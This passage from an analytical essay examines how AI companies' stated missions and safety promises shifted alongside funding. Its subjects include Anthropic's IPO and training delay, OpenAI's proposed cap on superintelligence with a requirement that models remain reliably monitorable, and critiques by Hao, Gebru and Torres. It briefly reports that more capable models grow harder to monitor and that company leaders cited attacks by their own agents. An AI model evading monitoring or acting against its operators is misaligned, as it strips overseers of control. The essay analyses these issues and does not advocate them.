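Google DeepMind's position is harder to establish. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis expressed support for the proposal, but credits Altman, not Hassabis, with matching the promise on evaluators. Hassabis's support fits his 2025 statement that racing makes AI harder to keep safe, but it does not commit Google to anything. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal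 Control'* (2026).

Governments were less receptive to a slowdown. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. The suspicion had some basis, since Amodei was inviting China to cooperate on safety while asking Washington to keep chips from China.

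### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public throughout this period. It confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the American securities regulator on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), published the prospectus on 26 October and listed on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest share offering on record.

The prospectus describes both Anthropic's mission and the dangers of AI. In their letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful could do harm as well as good. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* (2026) observed that Anthropic presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* (2026) found it paradoxical that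 Anthropic argued in the draft both that it had to make AI more powerful to make it safer and that more powerful AI was more likely to behave dangerously.

Anthropic's business plan is harder to reconcile with pacing than its warnings are. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that in the draft, Anthropic told investors that new models brought in customers and revenue, and that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the published version that Anthropic's core plan was recursive self-improvement, and that it expected to lose to its rivals without it. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous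 AI" while admitting that the AI's abilities might outpace safety.

Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research competes with model development for computing power. In a September post, it had said that safety received 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July, and 12% of the share used by AI systems doing research. Those figures are lower than a reader of Amodei's essays might expect, though research on training models well can also make them safer without counting as safety work.

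OpenAI also filed a draft prospectus in June, but the filing was confidential, so the public could not see how the company would describe its mission and its dangers to shareholders. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that OpenAI would not go public while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

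### Amodei explains why he would not stop

On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and for longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision.

The six-week delay is more than Anthropic's policy seemed to require, since no competitor had agreed to match it. Amodei called it "substantial" because American companies were so close together and only six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. It is between 6% and 12% of the "extra year or two" that he had thought could greatly reduce the risk. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week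 delay holds back about as much progress as a three-month delay would have in 2025.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that shareholders would punish a company for a short delay.

Amodei argued that the risk from AI depends on how carefully people build it, and he rejected the picture of a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. How to build AI therefore mattered as well as whether to build it. He believed that Anthropic had made the total risk smaller than it would have been without the company, and he cited its record as evidence, including the times it had given up revenue or part of its lead. He also admitted that leading the field makes Anthropic's example more influential but speeds up all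 AI development, and he did not show which effect was larger.

He still regarded a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" because he believed that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits were great, and that people could build it safely. On the last point, he added in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

The worry about authoritarian states is a reason for democracies not to halt alone, but it doesn't count against a halt that every country observes. Mowshowitz pressed this point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), where he asked Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone. AI's benefits are a reason not to give it up for good, but Amodei had already argued that a delay of a year or two was worth it. The remaining argument against a halt is the belief that people can build AI safely,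 and Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei believed this or how he would find out in time if he was wrong.

Anthropic raised the same difficulty in 2023, when it wrote that the worst case might look like the best one until very powerful systems existed. Unless the company specifies what evidence would persuade it, outsiders can't tell whether it has reached the point at which it promised to stop.

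### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

The same day, Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They wrote that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control of the future, and gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. In April OpenAI had treated empowerment as something it might have to trade for safety, but now it presented empowerment as a reason for safety.

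This argument depends on which benefit a company promises. If the promise is a cure for cancer, a machine that nobody understands might still deliver it, so Amodei has to base his case for caution on the danger. But a machine beyond human control cannot give people more power over their own lives, however well it treats them. OpenAI made this point about a "perfectly aligned" system, one that does just what people want. People who cannot follow what such a system is doing, or why, have to trust that it is behaving well.

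OpenAI proposed two rules for the industry. The first would limit how far superintelligence may exceed people, and the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each level of capability. At the first such level, they would have to show that people could still reliably monitor what a model was doing, because OpenAI had found that more capable models were harder to monitor. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on 22 November.

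To mark the levels, OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and if *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the words that really came next, then

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*))^(1/*n*).

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

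Perplexity is useful because it is a single number that improves fairly steadily as models grow. But it depends on the text, and a model that has already seen the test passage will score too well. Developers can also make a model much more capable after it has learned to predict text, by training it on tasks or giving it longer to think, and its perplexity may not improve at all. A perplexity score also doesn't show how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

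OpenAI ended by saying that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading developer should be willing to say the same. In 2023 it had written that stopping superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult". The two statements are compatible, because the 2023 one was about whether the world could stop superintelligence, not whether OpenAI would choose to build it. But if OpenAI stopped and others carried on, people could still lose control of the future, so its preference can protect humanity only if its rivals share it or governments impose it on them.

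Altman had been moving in this direction since September. Two days after replying to Amodei, he warned that AI could go very badly if people lost control of it or if one person or company gained too much power, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Later that month he told the United Nations Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* (2026) reported this and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models.

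### What each company would do alone

| | Did or promised alone | Depends on others |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Admit outside evaluators; delay training its next model by at least six weeks; stop if it comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely | A common rate of progress, legal limits on recursive self-improvement, an agreement with China |
| OpenAI | Admit outside evaluators; pause training and testing of its most capable models in September; publish its perplexity results over time | Shared capability levels, the limit on how far AI may exceed people |

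Both companies explain the entries in the right-hand column by saying that acting alone puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI wrote that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards. Amodei asked for a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, and a ban on training or releasing models beyond certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Such a law would restrict the plan Anthropic had described to its investors, but it would also restrict competitors, so Anthropic could hold back without fear of losing to them.

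Admitting evaluators is the one promise that both companies made unilaterally, and it is also the easiest to check. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given them the full access of an employee, partly because each has trade secrets to protect, but he still thought the commitment excellent. The evaluators' job includes reporting when a company breaks its promises, but they can report only what the company lets them see.

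## Why the justifications changed: the competing explanations

Between 2015 and 2026, OpenAI stopped promising to share its research, removed its cap on investors' profits and then asked for a limit on superintelligence. Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and nine months later delayed its next model. Five explanations could account for such changes, and each leads to a different prediction.

1. Commercial pressure. The companies needed money and dropped promises that investors disliked. If so, the changes should fall close to funding deals and should mostly remove limits on making money.
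2. Rivalry between companies and between countries. Each company fitted its promises to what its competitors were doing. If so, changes should follow a rival's move, and the companies' wording should grow more alike.
3. Learning from products in use. Releasing AI taught the companies things they could not have known earlier. If so, they should be able to point to particular events, and the lessons should sometimes make them more cautious.
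4. A change of audience. The leaders wrote first for recruits, then for investors, and later for governments and the public. If so, texts from the same months should differ according to who was meant to read them.
5. Sincere changes of view. If so, private messages should agree with public ones, and some changes should cost the company money.

Commercial pressure and rivalry are especially hard to separate as explanations. OpenAI's founders decided in 2017 that they needed far more money, largely because Google could already spend that much, so rivalry created the commercial pressure.

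### Did the wording or the money come first?

The table sets thirteen new or changed statements beside the nearest recorded funding deals. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to publish their yearly revenue while they were private, so the table lists their sources of income without annual figures. The amounts for OpenAI's deals of January 2023 and April 2025 come from *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), and Anthropic's January 2025 valuation comes from Hao's *An Excerpt from Empire of AI*.

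| Company and date | Money | Wording | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2016 | Donations only, far below the $1 billion announced | Promises to spread AI's benefits, no longer AI itself | Wording first |
| OpenAI, April 2018 | Donations only; investors from March 2019 | Expects to need "substantial resources" and to publish less | Wording first, by 11 months |
| OpenAI, March 2019 | First capped-profit investors; $1 billion from Microsoft in July | Adds health care, education and science to the reasons for AGI | Together |
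| Anthropic, May 2021 | $124 million; no product | Research to make AI reliable, with one phrase about benefit | Together |
| OpenAI, February 2023 | $10 billion from Microsoft in January; income from ChatGPT and licences | Calls the profit cap a safety measure; weakens the promise to help a careful rival | Money first, by a month |
| Anthropic, March 2023 | Up to $4 billion from Amazon in September; Claude newly on sale | Argues that safety research needs frontier models | Wording first, by six months |
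| OpenAI, September 2024 | $6.6 billion late in the year | Altman promises better lives for everyone and says little about danger | Wording first |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Close to a deal valuing it at $60 billion by January | Amodei forecasts cures and growth in detail | Wording first, by about three months |
| OpenAI, May 2025 | Up to $40 billion in a round of April | Counts use of ChatGPT as fulfilling the mission; calls the profit cap out of date | Money first, by a month |
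| OpenAI, November 2025 | Ordinary shares since October | Drops freedom from financial return, and "safely", from its tax return | Money first, by six years |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Draft prospectus in June | Drops the promise to pause whatever rivals do | Wording before the share sale |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | $81 billion share sale in November | Amodei asks the industry to slow down | Wording first, by two months |
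| OpenAI, November 2026 | Share sale put off | Would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future | No deal to compare |

The commercial explanation could still hold even though the wording came before the deal in seven of the thirteen rows, because companies plan funding rounds months ahead and have time to prepare their readers. When OpenAI published the Charter's line about resources, Altman was already designing an investment with capped returns. Wording published before a deal may therefore be part of it. Leaders may also have held a belief all along and only written it down after a deal.

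Closeness in time also proves little. Suppose a company raises money once a year, and a critic counts every statement made within three months before or after a deal. Half of all dates fall in that window, so about six of twelve statements would count by chance, and nine or more would count about 7% of the time. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money more often than the table shows, which makes coincidences more likely. The statements in the table are not independent, since Altman wrote or signed several of them. The table also leaves out years in which a company raised money and kept its wording the same. For example, the phrase about financial return in OpenAI's tax returns did not change from 2019 to 2023.

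So a dozen events can rule out the simple explanation that the companies got money and then changed their promises, but they cannot show what caused a particular change. The companies' stated reasons and the details of the deals are more useful for that.

The end of OpenAI's profit cap is the clearest evidence of commercial pressure, because investors, including SoftBank, had made their funding conditional on the restructuring. Rivalry best explains Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to stop promising a pause, because the company cited its competitors as the reason. OpenAI was already racing DeepMind in 2015, when its promises to the public were most generous, so rivalry explains much less about its early years.

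Learning is harder to judge as an explanation. Before 2026, nearly all the lessons OpenAI reported were convenient for it. It concluded that releasing products early was safer than waiting, that its worry about GPT-2 had been misplaced, and that people would do far more good than harm with ChatGPT. These conclusions may all be true, but when a company reports only welcome lessons, an outsider can't easily tell whether it is learning or making excuses. The turn to pacing in 2026 is better evidence of learning, since the leaders cited attacks by their own agents and drew a conclusion that was bad for business.

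A change of audience accounts for changes in tone better than changes in substance. It explains why Anthropic could list competitive races among AI's dangers in March 2023 and pitch a race to investors the following month. But it does not explain why the wording of OpenAI's tax returns changed five times, since their official reader was always the same.

### What the leaders wrote in private

In July 2025 Amodei told Anthropic's staff, in a Slack message obtained by WIRED, that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as accepting that the money would "enrich dictators" and writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. His reason was that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more"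 to invest, and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money, according to The American Bazaar, which cites CNBC. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called the change an "ethical reversal".

Nine months before the memo, Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI arrives. A defender could say he kept to this, because an investor with a small stake doesn't set terms, and selling shares to a Gulf fund doesn't give its government chips or models. But a company that relies on an investor for its next funding round has a reason to avoid offending it, and Amodei himself called the arrangement "a real downside".

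Amodei's public argument did not change. In 2026 he was still writing that democracies must stay ahead. The memo is strong evidence that the need for money changed what Anthropic was willing to do. It is also some evidence that he believes his own case, because he gave his staff the same reason for staying at the frontier that Anthropic had given the public in 2023. However, he may have expected the memo to leak.

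OpenAI's contract with Microsoft provides another check on these explanations. *The AGI Mythology*, a critique by the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, cites a December 2024 report that the two companies had defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. The definition mattered because their original deal had excluded AGI from what Microsoft could sell. A profit figure is easier to verify than whether a system outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter. But a very popular product could earn $100 billion without being able to do most jobs, and a system that cured diseases free of charge would not meet the profit definition.

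The private documents show motives that the public texts leave out. Sutskever linked openness to recruitment in 2016, and the founders admitted in 2017 that the prospect of wealth had affected their judgement. None of the documents shows a leader who doubted his own warnings about AI.

### Companies that started later

Newer companies help to test whether OpenAI's nonprofit past shaped its argument, because they never had to explain why a charity was selling things.

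Musk announced xAI in July 2023, less than four months after he signed the letter asking for a pause. He said its aim was to understand the universe, and he suggested that a very curious AI would keep people alive because a world with people is more interesting than one without them. The promised benefit is knowledge, and human survival is a by-product. The AI's curiosity is a weak reason for confidence, since a scientist may find an animal fascinating and still treat it badly.

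Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence with two partners that June. In its launch statement, the company promised to release nothing before its single product, a safe superintelligence, and hardly described what people would gain from it. The founders said this plan would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. OpenAI had said something close to this about being a nonprofit in 2015, but Safe Superintelligence was a company with investors. They put in $1 billion within three months, though it is unclear how long they will wait for a company with nothing to sell. A company could evidently raise a great deal of money without promising cures or abundance, so commercial pressure alone does not explain why OpenAI and Anthropic promised so much.

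Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025) that AI's greatest effect would come from everyone having a superintelligence of their own to help them reach their goals, make things and "be a better friend". He accused unnamed competitors of wanting to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". In the letter's one short passage on danger, he said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might retreat from open release.

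He gave a much longer argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that because people's values conflict, no single superintelligence could be good for everybody, so safety must come from a balance of power. He said the courts would become unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are today if everyone had one. He applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business.

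Brockman had made much the same case for OpenAI in 2016, and it is still weakest on engineered viruses. Zuckerberg admitted that there are few precedents for judging biological risks and said that Meta should adjust if harmful examples appeared, but the first example might be an epidemic. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* also pointed out that he compared one owner with universal ownership and skipped the likelier case, where everyone has some AI and a few people have far more.

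PPC Land, a trade publication for advertisers, also counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" by Zuckerberg and no mention of advertising, which brought Meta $59.36 billion in one quarter. Meta planned to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026. Its advertising income gives it less need of the resource argument, and in the 2025 letter Zuckerberg presented Meta's resources as a qualification for building AI.

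xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Meta, which have no nonprofit past, argue differently from OpenAI. In these texts they don't claim a duty to humanity like the one in OpenAI's Charter, and they don't apologise for making money. But DeepMind was also a business from the start, and it promised to solve everything, so a company doesn't need a nonprofit past to make a grand promise.

A stronger pattern is that companies tend to promise benefits that suit what they already have. Meta has billions of users and promises each of them a personal agent. Safe Superintelligence had respected researchers and no customers, and promised safety. OpenAI began to describe free use of its products as part of its mission after ChatGPT became popular. This supports the commercial explanation without relying on dates, although companies may simply be promising what they can deliver. The pattern is also compatible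 with sincere belief. By 2026 OpenAI and Meta both wrote frequently about empowerment, but Altman had proposed "individual empowerment" as OpenAI's purpose in June 2015, ten years before Zuckerberg's letter.

### Three critical accounts

The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for a profile published in MIT Technology Review in February 2020. She found a "misalignment" between what the company said in public and how it worked in private, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020). *OpenAI Under Fire*, a summary of the profile, adds that critics saw even the 100-fold cap on returns as a ploy. A cap that high does indicate to investors how much the company hopes to earn.

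In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, Hao argues that OpenAI's mission "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism" but became a formula for gathering resources and power. The mission's grand purpose attracts talented people, and its vagueness lets whoever is in charge reinterpret it, according to her account as reproduced in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*. She said in Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI* that people used to joke that every OpenAI employee would define AGI differently. As examples of reinterpretation, she lists six meanings the mission has had, from sharing research without regard to profit in 2015 to giving people free tools in 2024.

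The list is persuasive about OpenAI's conduct but less reliable about its wording. The 2016 entry quotes a private email from Sutskever, and the entry for the capped-profit period quotes the Charter, which came out eleven months before the cap. The Charter's central sentence, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, has not changed since April 2018. This is still consistent with her argument about vagueness, because OpenAI would not need to edit a sentence that fits almost any policy.

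Hao compares the AI companies to colonial empires. She writes that they take other people's data, art, land and water, exploit cheap labour, and use the threat of a rival empire as an excuse. Her strongest evidence is about people the mission is supposed to serve, such as Kenyan workers who filtered violent text for OpenAI for very low pay. She also rejects the inevitability argument, since in her view this kind of AI came from "thousands of subjective choices" by the few people in a position to make them. Tom Johnson, a technical writer who reviewed her book, thought the comparison too broad because the companies have no armies and must obey national laws, and because the only empire she discusses in detail is the British East India Company. He also reported the criticism that her stories of individual workers might not be representative.

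Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they argue that the ideas behind AGI have roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the movement to build AGI still has many of the same discriminatory attitudes. They argue that the movement's members use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. According to TIME, they also think these ideologies lead followers to tolerate almost any means of making the future they hope for slightly more likely.

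There is good evidence that these movements and the companies are connected. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit, and Legg discussed extinction on LessWrong. The Gulf memo also has the structure that Gebru and Torres describe, accepting a present wrong for the sake of a place at the frontier. The argument is weaker when it infers current attitudes from these connections, because the origin of an idea doesn't show what the people who hold it now believe. Amodei's hope of curing disease in poor countries should be judged on its own merits. Shared ideas present from the beginning also can't explain why the wording changed, though they may explain why the goal of building AGI never did.

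A company can use a phrase as broad as "benefit humanity" to avoid accountability, but the same phrase in OpenAI's legal purpose gave two attorneys general the power to intervene in 2025.

The most useful part of the paper may be Gebru and Torres's advice that researchers work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures, instead of trying to build a machine that knows everything. Nobody can list everything that a general system should do, so nobody can test it as thoroughly as a specialised one. Tegmark also preferred specialised tools, and Amodei's objection to relying on them applies here too.

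Belsunces Gonçalves, of the Open University of Catalonia, offers a financial explanation. He distinguishes ordinary hype, which collapses if a particular product disappoints, from "deep hype", which promises a transformation of civilisation at no fixed date. Nothing that happens this year can refute that promise, so investors keep paying. Visible successes such as ChatGPT make it look credible, while warnings of extinction make it look important and make AI's builders look like responsible guardians. He lists nine kinds of uncertainty that keep the promise open, including what AGI means, when it will arrive and who will govern it. Like Barkett's study of the 2024 essays, this is an interpretation of selected texts.

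It explains well why leaders can promise so much with so little risk of being proved wrong. Altman, for example, has also said that after AGI "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way". But Belsunces Gonçalves describes an "ever-receding" horizon, while the forecast dates have moved closer. Hassabis thought human-level AI was "decades away" in 2016, and by 2025 he expected AGI around 2030. Legg's 2011 forecast, which gave even odds by 2028, will soon be easy to check. The paper also treats AGI as infeasible, which is the point in dispute, and it wrongly places the 2023 letter asking for a pause after Altman's Senate testimony that May. The letter came out two months before he testified.

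The larger problem with the deep hype explanation is that both hopeful and fearful claims count as evidence for it. A critic can say that a company asking for no regulation is protecting its profits, and that one asking for strict laws, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, is protecting its lead. Either charge may be right in a given case, but we can't use the theory to tell which, because it fits both requests.

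### The companies' defence: scale widened access

The companies' best answer is that money and scale did more for ordinary people than the original promises could have done. The research OpenAI published in 2016 was useful mainly to people who could read it and had the computers to apply it. Far more people could use ChatGPT, most of them without paying, but the computers that ran it cost money. Altman made an early version of this argument in 2020, when he defended selling access to OpenAI's model through an API, which lets other people's software use a model over the internet. In his reply to Hao's profile, he called this a "strategy for openness and benefit sharing". Hao describes the decision as walling off the model.

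Both descriptions are accurate. The API let a small company use a model it could never have afforded to train, but the company could not inspect the model or keep a copy. Revenue therefore did a great deal to let as many people as possible *use* AI, but little to advance the 2015 aim of distributing AI itself.

Hao's alternative is smaller AI that a community controls, such as a speech-recognition tool that helps preserve Māori-language recordings. Johnson doubted that such projects could compete with general-purpose products, and pointed out that OpenAI also began with altruistic aims before finding that it needed large sums of money. He is probably right about the competition for customers. But a tool for the Māori archives can be useful without competing with ChatGPT, and it costs so little that its developers wouldn't need to offer investors capped profits or raise money in the Gulf.

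The defence also covers only existing products. It gives OpenAI a good reason to have raised money and sold subscriptions, but not to build superintelligence, unless the money that pays for the free versions depends on investors who expect something much bigger than those products.
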